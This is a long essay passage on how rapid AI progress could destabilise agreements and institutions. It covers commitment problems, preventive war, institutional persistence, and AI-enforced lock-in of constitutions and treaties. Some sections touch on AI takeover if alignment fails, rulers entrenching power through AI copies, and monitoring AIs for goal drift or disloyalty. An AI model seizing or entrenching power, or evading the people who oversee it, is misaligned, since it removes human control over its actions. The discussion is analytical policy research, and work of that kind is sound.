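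The example also assumes that the shift in power happens on its own. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses work by Alex Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that shifts large and fast enough to cause wars usually come from a deliberate investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival can see the investment and threaten to attack, the rising state may decide not to make it, which prevents both the shift and the war. The danger is greatest when the investment is hard to see. On this account, a government that trains advanced AI in secret creates more risk than one that does so openly.

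Historians disagree about how often fear of decline has caused wars. A. J. P. Taylor claimed in 1954 that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Preventive motives are easy to find after the fact, though, because one side in almost any war was losing ground by some measure.

### States that fear a rival's AI

The commitment problem could become severe if AI gave one state a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no other state could resist. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular contribute to a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

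*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that governments may not attack to prevent their own decline, because they may not see it coming. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. But the paper also argues that states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's leading AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

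Seeing what a rival is doing could thus help or hurt, depending on the timing. A government that sees a rival's investment early can try to deter it, but one that first sees an intelligence explosion already under way may conclude that it has only weeks to act. Inspections would be safer if they began before the explosion than if they were what first revealed it.

Doubt about whether the shift will happen also makes peace easier. In the last row of the table, the declining side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its prospects will collapse next year and otherwise expects no change. A deal is possible as long as that side puts the chance below about 39%. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) makes a similar point about how the United States could reassure its adversaries. If they were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them, a believable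 promise of restraint would be difficult, though perhaps feasible with great policy effort and technical breakthroughs. According to the paper, adversaries are more likely to be worried but unsure, and measures that showed restraint might then keep their worry below the level at which they would start a war.

A promise would be easier to believe if its enforcement didn't depend on the rising state's goodwill, and some writers propose using AI to enforce it.

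*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two countries, each comparing its payoffs from deploying AGI first and second. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", a country expects to lose by going first, because of the risk of misaligned AI and global ruin, but expects to lose even more by coming second, so both countries race. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this model because they don't change those payoffs.

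This result holds only if coming second is very bad. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive strategic advantage. It also points out that a race needs a clearly defined finish, and that there is no comparable race to GDP. If a country could catch up within a year or two of coming second, it would have much less reason to deploy unsafe AI or break a treaty.

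States may also fight over the sources of power themselves, where each concession makes the other side a little stronger. Powell reports Fearon's surprising result that the two sides never fight, even early on, before the concessions add up, as long as small concessions produce only small changes in the odds of winning a war. The rising side keeps demanding the most that the other will concede without fighting. War becomes likely when one small concession causes a jump in the odds, as when a state gives up a mountain pass. In Powell's version, with a tenth of the total at risk, a sufficiently patient side is sure to fight if the jump is larger than about 11 percentage points. Selling computer chips might cause a similar jump. A country could sell its rival chips for years with little effect on the balance of power, then find that the next shipment would let the rival begin an intelligence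 explosion.

### Elites with temporary power

The same reasoning applies within a country. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that political elites might briefly gain much more de facto power (the ability to get their way regardless of the law) when technology changes rapidly, and might use it to take control of institutions.

An elite with a temporary advantage is in the position of the declining side in Powell's model. Suppose a government has sole use of the most capable AI but expects its opponents to have something as good within a year. The opponents could promise to protect the government's supporters later, but they would have little reason to keep the promise. The government might therefore use its advantage while it lasts to rewrite election law or fill the courts with allies.

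Companies could also gain such an advantage. Cunningham and colleagues think that small gaps in technical skill between AI developers could become large gaps in capability and power. They present these political arguments only as brief warnings and do not model them. Their formal model concerns whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They roughly calculate that progress would keep accelerating if each one-point gain on a broad index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual effect since early 2025 at about 9%, using a survey figure they consider too high. They also think the effect has been growing. In September 2026, the conditions for a sudden spike in power therefore seemed to be approaching but had not yet been met.

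### Why people keep institutions they dislike

Expecting change can make agreements more fragile, but it can also protect them. In *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence* (2020), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call an institution *strategically stable* if people who want to change it, and could, keep it anyway because they fear the further changes that would follow.

Suppose a king's court receives 5 units a year under absolute monarchy. It would receive 6 under a constitutional monarchy, because trade would grow, but only 2 under full democracy. The merchants who would control the new parliament prefer democracy and would introduce it a year later. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the absolute monarchy is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the court. Reform would bring it 6 in the first year and 2 a year after that, which is worth 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24. The court therefore refuses the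 reform, although it would welcome a constitutional monarchy that was sure to last.

This is also a commitment problem. The merchants would gladly promise to stop at constitutional monarchy if the court could believe them. Because it can't, the court keeps the old institution in place, whereas the declining side in Powell's example responds to similar doubts by breaking the peace.

Now suppose the merchants might not succeed. If they have a 3% chance each year of bringing in democracy, reform is worth about 51.5 to the court, so the court reforms, but if the chance is 5%, reform is worth about 47.6 and the court keeps the absolute monarchy. A small increase in the expected chance of further change can therefore be enough to preserve an institution.

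But the old institution may be in danger too. Suppose reform would lead to democracy after a year, as in the original example, but absolute monarchy now carries a yearly risk of a revolution that would leave the court with nothing. If the risk is 10% a year, keeping the monarchy is worth about 26.3 to the court, more than the 24 from reform. If it is 15%, keeping the monarchy is worth about 21.3, so the court reforms even though it knows democracy will follow.

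People tend to give up an institution if they think keeping it is the greater risk, and to keep it if they think reforming it would lead to further, unwelcome changes. For example, the United States Constitution lets two thirds of the state legislatures require Congress to call a convention for proposing amendments. The states have never done so, and some people who want amendments oppose a convention because they fear what else it might propose.

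Governments might treat an AI treaty in the same way. A state that disliked the treaty's limits on training could still refuse to renegotiate if it expected a rival to be in a stronger position by the time the talks ended. Rapid change would then keep the treaty in force, but only while the governments that feared renegotiation could still block it.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin had already built a more general model of institutions in *Political Economy in a Changing World* (2015). In it, random events change both what people gain from each institution and who has the power to choose the next one. The model assumes that institutions and people can each be ranked, for instance institutions from least to most democratic and people from richest to poorest, and that people further along their ranking gain more from moving institutions further along theirs. Under these assumptions, the paper proves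 that an equilibrium exists in which each choice depends only on current circumstances and takes later choices into account.

An equilibrium in this model is a plan for what people will do in each situation. Following the plan may mean changing an institution repeatedly, whereas in an institutional equilibrium the institution stays as it is. In one application of the model, a moderate government in a country where extremists threaten to take power might withhold political rights it would otherwise grant, because it fears that the extremists would use them.

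In their 2020 essay, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that most institutions are constantly changing, but that earlier choices still shape how they change and how they respond to shocks. If so, rapid change after an intelligence explosion would not by itself erase the effects of an early settlement. Two countries facing the same advances in AI could still develop differently because they started with different rules. However, the proofs assume that people understand the odds of future events and can work out what others will do. That would be hard if people could not say what kinds of AI would exist in a year.

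### Fast change without a shift in power

In these models, new technology does not in itself threaten agreement. Suppose a new technology doubles yearly output from next year onwards, and the side that was declining in the worked example now keeps its 0.7 chance of winning a war. The whole stream of output is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and fighting today would bring that side 0.7 × 0.9 × 19, or about 12. If it waits, the other side could secure 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 by force next year, leaving up to 14.6 for the first side. This is worth 13.14 today, and adding this year's unit of output brings the total to 14.14. The two sides can still reach a deal because this is more than the first side would get by fighting today.

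If that side's chance of winning falls to 0.3 at the same time, the most it can get by waiting is 7.66, so it fights. The boom even makes the agreement slightly more fragile, because more of the total lies in the future and can't be used for payments today. The lowest chance of winning that allows a deal rises from 0.54 to about 0.57.

West Germany's fast growth after 1949 made most groups richer but did not shift power in this way, because it gave none of them the means to overturn the constitution.

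Technology can also endanger an agreement without favouring either side, by rewarding whoever attacks first. Powell shows that this works like a shift in power, because a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike. If war would destroy a tenth of what the two states are bargaining over and both are patient, talks are sure to break down once a state's chance of winning is more than about 11 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked first. Two states with equally good AI could exceed that threshold if AI made surprise cyberattacks much more effective.

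An agreement's chance of surviving an intelligence explosion should therefore depend more on the gaps between the parties than on the pace of progress. If a lead of a few weeks let one party pull further ahead, the others would have reason to break the agreement before they fell too far behind. Cunningham and colleagues' warning about small technical gaps suggests that a small lead is more likely to grow in this way when AI speeds up its own development, because the party that is slightly ahead then also improves faster.

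## The view that AI could make the first settlement permanent

A shift in power can wreck an agreement because nobody can hold the stronger side to its earlier promises. AI might be able to enforce them. If the soldiers and police behind an agreement were AI systems built to uphold it, the agreement could last after the people who made it stopped supporting it, and perhaps after they died. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that such an arrangement could last for millions of years. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that events this century are fairly likely to shape the very distant future, through AI enforcement and several other means.

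In an earlier book, MacAskill compared society to molten glass, which people can shape only until it cools. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review on the blog Crooked Timber, identifies his pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity" as contentious. This pattern is roughly that of critical-juncture theory, but applied to a whole civilisation and without the usual expectation that the rigid phase will end.

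Finnveden and colleagues define *lock-in* as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Human extinction would be one example. The philosopher Toby Ord had instead defined lock-in by how hard it is to change things afterwards. That definition works poorly for a ruler who could dissolve her regime at any time but never will, since the regime is just as durable as one she couldn't dissolve. An institutional equilibrium is similar, since it lasts even though some people could change it.

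### Why past regimes ended

Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever, but none has succeeded. Finnveden and colleagues describe four kinds of reasons why they failed and ask which would remain once AI could do all the work a government needs.

Foreign powers have ended many regimes. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also force change without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI would not by itself remove the threat of change from outside. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, considers competition between societies the source of instability that new technology is least likely to end. That competition might still end if one country pulled far ahead, if the great powers divided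 up territory and kept to the division, or if defence became much easier than attack.

Death and succession ended others, or changed what they stood for. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not age, and backup copies would protect them from accidents and assassins. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, evidently because most lose power in some other way first.

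New technology has favoured new values and new rulers. Farming let large groups live close together, which encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity, but Finnveden and colleagues think it could stop mattering much earlier. Inventions determine who rules only when the contenders are fairly evenly matched. If one coalition controlled nearly all the world's armed force, it is hard to see what invention would let a powerless faction overtake it.

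Rebellion is the cause that AI could change most directly. Governments depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or join a coup. The Weimar Republic, for example, had to rely on judges and officers it had inherited from the empire. A government whose army and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems would not depend on human cooperation to carry out its orders. Its opponents would have to defeat it by force, and would have little chance if it were much stronger.

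Collier and Collier's remark that every juncture's legacy must end fits a historical record in which all four causes operated. The remark is weaker evidence about a world in which some of those causes had stopped.

### How AI could enforce a constitution

In an *AGI-enforced institution*, AI systems interpret and enforce the rules they were built to uphold. MacAskill's main example begins with a *hegemon*, meaning a country, company, alliance or world government that nobody else can resist militarily. In this example, a world government adopts a constitution that guarantees elections and bans any weapon able to kill more than a million people.

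The government first has to specify the rules in enough detail. Texts leave gaps. Finnveden and colleagues point out, for example, that we can't tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. An AI could question the drafters at length about unusual cases and record their answers. If scientists learned to emulate human brains on computers, the drafters could also leave copies of themselves to answer later questions.

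Next, developers have to *align* an AI with the constitution, which means giving it the goal of upholding the constitution as the drafters meant it. Companies already train AI models on written principles, which they sometimes call constitutions. In the method that *Living constitutions* (2026) describes, a model learns first from its own answers, revised to fit the principles, and then from feedback based on the principles instead of on human ratings. These constitutions govern how a model responds to its users, and current models don't follow them reliably enough to be trusted with an army.

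Finnveden and colleagues expect that developers could eventually do much better, partly because enforcing a constitution requires solving only an easier version of the alignment problem. AI of about human ability would be enough. A hegemon could ban competing systems, so its own systems would not have to be the fastest or cheapest, and developers could spend years studying them. An AI enforcing the weapons ban would need to stop flagrant violations, but it would not have to judge every borderline case exactly as the drafters would.

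The AI then needs the power to enforce the rules. It could run the government itself, or developers could build every military and police AI to obey the constitution, to accept the constitutional AI's rulings in disputes, and to stop anyone from building armed systems that would not do the same. In the most extreme version, the government would assign an AI to watch each person. At 2022 prices, renting chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 a year per person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a hegemon would need nearly this much surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or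 leaving to settle parts of space beyond its control.

Enforcement of this kind would change whose support is needed to alter the rules. Army commanders or a popular president can often set aside an ordinary constitution without following its amendment procedure. Under AI enforcement, only the written procedure would work, and if the drafters had included none, nobody could change the rules. A carelessly chosen amendment rule would therefore do far more harm than it does now.

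### Copies and majority votes

The government also has to keep the constitution and the AI intact. Computer memory occasionally fails, and over a million years the failures would add up. *Digital error correction* deals with this by storing extra information that lets a computer detect and repair damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies and, where they differ, use the version most of them share.

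Suppose each copy stores a single digit, 0 or 1, and has a 1% chance of flipping in any year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip in the same year. Exactly two can flip in three ways, each with a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and all three flip with a chance of 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which adds up to about 0.0003, or one in 3,400. If the computer compares the copies each year and corrects any that the others outvote, every year starts with identical copies.

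| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in a year | Chance of at least one failure in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | Almost certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.04% |

Each extra pair of copies makes failure roughly thirty times less likely. A constitution a million digits long would have a million times as many places for errors, but ten more copies would more than make up for that. Without the yearly repairs, each copy would have about a 43% chance of being wrong after a century, and a vote among the copies would be unreliable. Engineers also have codes that need less storage, and they can protect calculations by running each step on several machines and using the most common result.

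The arithmetic assumes copies fail independently. A fire or a hacker could damage every copy in one building, so the government would spread them around the world. Only a worldwide disaster or deliberate action could then destroy them all. Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems could survive most worldwide natural disasters, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, and AI could run on nuclear power.

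Majority voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy shares. If the developers gave the AI a subtly wrong goal at the start, error correction would preserve that goal as reliably as it would a correct one.

### Consulting the originals

An AI that enforces laws has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals, so perfect storage is not enough to make a settlement permanent. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, the government could protect the file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's may be too. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AGI would have goals separate enough to stay stable.

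The proposed remedy is to store unaltered copies of the original AI and consult them when a new kind of case comes up. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

Suppose that, a century after the constitution takes effect, an engineer invents a machine that moves asteroids for mining but could also steer one towards a city. To find out whether the weapons ban covers it, the government starts up several of the originals, which have never heard of the machine, and gives each the facts and arguments in a different order. They discuss the case and vote. If their answers depend on the order, the government knows that something irrelevant is affecting their judgement.

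The originals could also supervise the AIs that do the daily work. An original might read a fair summary of an experienced AI's decision and object that it broke a rule the drafters never wanted anyone to break. The government could then reset that AI to an earlier state. The government could also test copies in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

But learning enough to judge the machine would itself change an original somewhat. Finnveden and colleagues accept that whether a change counts as drift or as a sensible response to new facts depends on the goal. If the originals kept disagreeing, a cautious government could choose a safe but less than ideal option, such as banning the machine, and keep its AIs away from the arguments that had divided the originals. At the extreme, it could stop all research in philosophy or new technology so that no unfamiliar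 cases arose.

### Treaties that AI enforces

Two states could bind themselves in much the same way without a hegemon. Each would build its military and police AIs to uphold a treaty and let the other state check them. MacAskill thinks advances in *interpretability*, the study of how AI systems work internally, could make such checks possible in principle. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse also suggest that third-party "treaty bots" could enforce such treaties.

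This would address the commitment problem directly. In the earlier example, the declining side attacks even though both sides would prefer a peaceful split that is worth 6.8 units to the declining side. It could receive the 6.8 by taking all of this year's unit and about 0.64 units in every later year. Normally it can't rely on the 0.64, because the rising side could threaten war next year and demand more. If the rising side's army consisted of AIs that refused to fight for a larger share, that threat wouldn't be credible, and the declining side could rely on receiving the 0.64.

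Ending the commitment problem would have benefits beyond avoiding wars. States that can't trust each other's promises also miss gains from trade and, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* points out, spend heavily on arms races.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a more modest design, in which a state's AI agents obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that the action might breach, consider the plausible readings of each, and estimate the chance of a breach. It would refuse if the chance was above an agreed limit. Such agents might also help states prove their good faith. Agents that were loyal to a government but ignored the law might break a treaty for its benefit without orders, and other states couldn't tell whether the government had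 ordered the breach.

Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that self-enforcing treaties would need fewer intrusive inspections, which can expose military secrets. But someone would still have to inspect the AI. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a worried rival would need to know that a state's known systems were safe and that it had no secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking much of the country's computing power. The known systems would also have to refuse to help build successors without the same restrictions. And an AI that would never design a weapon might still make scientific discoveries that let people design one.

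For enforcement by AI to help, both sides must also be able to install and check it before power shifts, because the declining side in the example has to decide this year whether to fight. If the same advances in AI both shift power and make the checks possible, the checks may come too late.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could agree on a compromise, build AI systems to represent it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it indefinitely. This means a hegemon could arise by agreement as well as by conquest. A temporary treaty can also be useful. For example, two states might bind themselves for ten years to get through a dangerous period and then renegotiate.

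### Other ways to control the future

Apart from AI enforcement, MacAskill argues that if AI accelerated medicine enough to stop ageing, the people in power during an intelligence explosion could stay in power indefinitely. He imagines a Stalin who had trained an AGI to imitate him closely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Sandberg's estimate suggests that a longer life alone would not help a dictator much. The copies would matter more, because they would also replace the colleagues and generals who might overthrow him.

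People could also choose the values of those who come after them. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs whose makers design their preferences, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need to watch citizens who were all designed to support him. Even a free society might stop changing its moral views if each generation gave its own views to the next.

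People might edit their own minds too. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence. Others might do the same under social pressure, to prove their loyalty to a party or abhorrence of some opinion. A preference is more likely to last if it includes the wish to keep it, as when someone wants to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting to obey him. Such edits would matter most if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

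A global concentration of power would remove the pressure of foreign competition. It would not necessarily fix the future completely, since a dictator might reconsider his values or give up power. MacAskill thinks this is unlikely, partly because nobody could make a dictator listen to opposing arguments. He adds that technological maturity and strong defences against attack would reduce other sources of disruption.

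### Lock-in without stasis

A society can keep changing after lock-in. MacAskill gives the example of one that cycles between boom and bust forever. In another of his examples, either the United States or China becomes the hegemon after someone builds superintelligence. The winner might later change its system of government dramatically, but the range of systems it was likely to adopt could still depend on which country it was.

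Pierson's urn illustrates the same point. After thousands of draws, the order of red and black balls is still unpredictable, but the share of each colour hardly changes. Similarly, a country could keep electing different governments and rewriting its laws every year even after AI enforcement had made it almost impossible for any government to abolish elections.

Karnofsky describes another form of lock-in, which could happen without anyone intending it. If societies kept competing militarily, the most aggressive and hard-working might end up populating most of the galaxy, whatever institutions they had started with. The kind of society that survived would be predictable, even though the particular wars and alliances would not. He contrasts this with a future that stays truly open, and suggests that keeping it open might require deliberate measures.

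MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether any particular regime does. His argument could therefore be right if values lasted, even if no constitution or agency lasted very long. Among institutions, his argument applies most directly to those that carry values forward, such as a constitution.

### Whether permanence is feasible, wanted and likely

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that permanence is feasible. They assume AGI exists, and their claim about millions of years applies to an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up and arm. They think the arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats are solid, but they are less certain about alignment because they can't identify and rule out every way an AI's goals might change. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to rule the world instead of ordinary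 politics continuing.

They are especially confident that a society could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by giving up technological progress entirely. Their case is therefore strongest for a hegemon that stops the rapid change, and applies less to one that lets it continue. A society that lasted trillions of years would have to spread into space and might meet aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that such a society is possible.

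Someone would also have to want permanence. Past leaders have gone to great lengths to suppress rival beliefs, and MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 people. People with gentler aims might want permanence to protect human rights, for example, or to ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. Finnveden and colleagues expect a post-AGI society to be very rich, which would make it easier to pay for stability. They regard disagreement among powerful groups as a bigger obstacle than the cost.

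Rapid change could itself make people want stable institutions, although uncertainty encouraged short-term rules in Latin America. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI greatly sped up wars and shifts of power, people might need much more stable institutions just to live out their natural lives in safety. Once people had set up surveillance and central enforcement, extending that stability much further might take little extra effort. But Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that almost nobody may want an institution that its own founders can't change.

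MacAskill argues that lasting effects are likely. When he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. He expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest, because even a small lead could grow quickly. He thinks the winners would probably try to keep their position. Each step is plausible, but he doesn't give each a probability or multiply the probabilities together.

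Overall, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. *Variance* measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will turn out either very good or worthless, with equal odds. If events this century moved the odds to about 79 to 21 in either direction, the variance would fall by a third. It would also fall by a third, on average, if this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise changed nothing. A drop of that size would be an enormous effect for one century, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

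The argument also doesn't show that the first settlement would be permanent. In a note in his collection *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill suggests modelling lock-in as an *absorbing state*, one that a process can enter but never leave. Suppose each new settlement has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and people replace it if it doesn't. The first settlement then has a 90% chance of being replaced, but there is a 65% chance that one of the first ten will last, and a 90% chance that one of the first 22 will. Finnveden and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that societies will probably stabilise eventually. A permanent settlement could therefore follow a long period of instability, provided that the chance of permanence did not keep shrinking.

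## The view that rapid change ends and settlement is only delayed

Institutions could also settle without AI to enforce them if rapid change ended. People who hold this view think that those who expect perpetual upheaval are mistaking a long transition for a permanent condition. Institutions might fail repeatedly during an intelligence explosion, but they could settle in the usual way once change slowed.

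In critical-juncture theory, a long upheaval can still count as a juncture, because a juncture has to be short only relative to its effects. If the upheaval lasted 30 years and the resulting arrangement lasted 3,000, the upheaval's temporal leverage would be 100, four times that of a two-year juncture whose result lasts 50 years. But most arrangements made early in those 30 years would be gone by the end. The ones that lasted would reflect who held power when change slowed, and early choices would matter mainly by affecting who that was.

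### Why change might end

In an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, MacAskill argues that societies will not necessarily always be in flux just because they always have been. He notes that a roulette wheel is wildly unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles in one slot.

The comparison to a roulette ball shows only that long instability can end. The ball stops because friction uses up its energy. Institutions would settle in the same way only if something used up the sources of change.

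Technological change might end because inventors run out of important things to discover. *Technological maturity* is the hypothetical point at which they have discovered essentially all of them, after which no invention could upset an institution. MacAskill adds that change would slow well before then, as fewer discoveries remained. He also expects advanced technology to reduce other disruptions. Leaders with better forecasts would make fewer mistakes, and governments could manage the epidemics, floods and droughts that have often upended the existing order. But better forecasts would also help a government's opponents.

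Some technologies are already close to their limits. A conventional silicon solar cell can turn at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity, and the best laboratory cells exceed 27%. It is harder to say whether technology as a whole has such a limit. Engineers who can no longer improve a component can often combine it with others in new ways, and nobody knows how many important combinations there are.

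### How much change could fit into a decade

Change could be extremely fast before it slowed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They expected AI research effort to grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued, because each year developers were running models about ten times as efficiently and with about 2.5 times as much computing power.

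Their conservative scenario assumes that AI matches human researchers only after electricity shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and that AI does not set off self-reinforcing improvements in software. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of technological progress at current rates. In their aggressive scenario, effort grows about a hundred-trillion-fold.

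These calculations treat research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would need research effort to grow roughly 1,000-fold, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Growth in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times that. Their overall estimate, a century's progress in a decade, is more cautious than the 300-year figure. In August 2025, MacAskill still thought explosive technological progress was more likely than not.

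The same model gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out, and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Without the allowance for experiments, effort that grows 600-fold over a decade yields a century of progress, while effort that grows ten-million-fold, about 17,000 times as much, yields only a little over three centuries. If growth in AI research effort later fell to the 4% a year of human research today, technological progress would eventually return to something like its present pace. Institutions could then get a period of calm long before there was nothing left to discover.

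MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a software feedback loop must level off eventually, but they think the ceiling is far away. By some measures, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and the best possible software is probably far more efficient than the brain.

### What the Sun's output allows

Material growth has firmer limits. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. The second figure is 2 × 10¹³ times the first. If energy use grew 30% a year, the number of years needed to reach the Sun's whole output would be:

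ln(2 × 10¹³) / ln(1.3) = 30.6 / 0.262 ≈ 117

Growth would have to move off the Earth much sooner. The planet receives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and energy use would pass that level in about 35 years. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, so using that much on Earth would make the planet uninhabitable.

| Yearly growth in energy use | Years to match all sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
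|---|---|---|
| 3% | 307 | 1,036 |
| 10% | 95 | 321 |
| 30% | 35 | 117 |
| 100% | 13 | 44 |

The limit would arrive abruptly. At 30% annual growth, a civilisation would go from using 1% of the Sun's output to needing all of it in about eighteen years.

Energy from other stars would not sustain such growth for long. Ships can't travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of their travel time, and doubling that time multiplies the volume by at most eight. At 30% growth a year, energy use multiplies by eight every eight years, so demand would soon exceed the supply from new stars. More efficient machines could keep raising output for a while after energy use levelled off, but physics also sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation.

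A century is short compared with the thousands of years a settlement might last afterwards, but it is more than three times as long as Germany's instability after 1918. Even if rapid change must end, several generations could live through the unsettled period.

### Change that needs no growth

The energy calculation puts a limit on how much people can build, but not on how often they change their religion, form new alliances or come to despise their grandparents' laws, since none of these requires a growing supply of energy.

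Coalitions can keep changing even when there is nothing new to divide. Suppose three parties share 100 units by majority vote. A and B agree to take 50 each. C offers B 60 and keeps 40, and B accepts. A then offers C an even split, which gives both more than they have. Two of the parties can always do better by taking the third's share, so no division is an institutional equilibrium and the bargaining can go on forever. Legislatures usually avoid such cycles by restricting who can make proposals and when, but those restrictions are themselves institutions that a majority may want to change.

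Many political upheavals also happened while technology changed slowly. More than twenty emperors ruled Rome between 235 and 284, and army revolts, civil wars and invasions brought most of them down. Most of the Latin American constitutions in Negretto's count fell to coups, crises and new coalitions. Technological maturity would remove one cause of institutional change and leave several others in place. MacAskill's wider argument therefore also relies on AGI-enforced constitutions and on rulers who don't die.

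### Defence-dominance and the division of power

Conquest is another source of change that might end. *Defence-dominance* means that defending territory or resources is much easier and cheaper than attacking them. MacAskill argues that if this remained true up to and at technological maturity, countries could keep a stable balance of power without any one of them dominating the world. Each country could then keep what it held at the start indefinitely.

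A simple example shows how strong the defence would have to be. Suppose two states share 10 units, and a war destroys a tenth of what each holds. An attacker takes everything left if it wins and keeps its own remaining units if it fails. If its chance of winning is *p*, a state that starts with 5 units can expect to have 9*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) after attacking, which is more than 5 only if *p* is above about 11%. A state that starts with 1 unit can expect 9*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*), so it gains by attacking if *p* is above about 1.2%. An unequal division therefore needs a stronger defence than an equal one, because the poorer state would gain more by winning and lose less by failing.

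Past periods of defence-dominance, such as those created by castles and trenches, ended when attackers found ways to overcome the defences. MacAskill thinks space settlement might be different, because the distances between stars could make a settled star system very hard to conquer. The first division of the stars would then matter enormously. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the groups with the most power when settlement began would control nearly all resources from then on. Auctioning the star systems instead would favour whoever was richest at the time.

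The stars could be divided up while everything else was still changing. MacAskill estimates that in minutes or hours the Sun produces enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A treaty on who may claim which stars might therefore be one of the first institutions to last.

Defence-dominance protects borders, however, and not the institutions inside them. A state that no foreign army could invade might still have a revolution.

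MacAskill suggests that a temporary hold on power could also last until change ended. A government that was secure for ten years might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. Four such periods, of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, would cover 150 years, longer than the 117 years in the energy calculation. If the government had a 90% chance of surviving each period, it would have about a 66% chance of surviving all four, compared with about 21% for fifteen ten-year periods at the same odds. But it would have to secure a longer period each time, which is hard if technology is also speeding up.

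### The pace of AI research in 2026

The recent evidence suggests that AI progress is accelerating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

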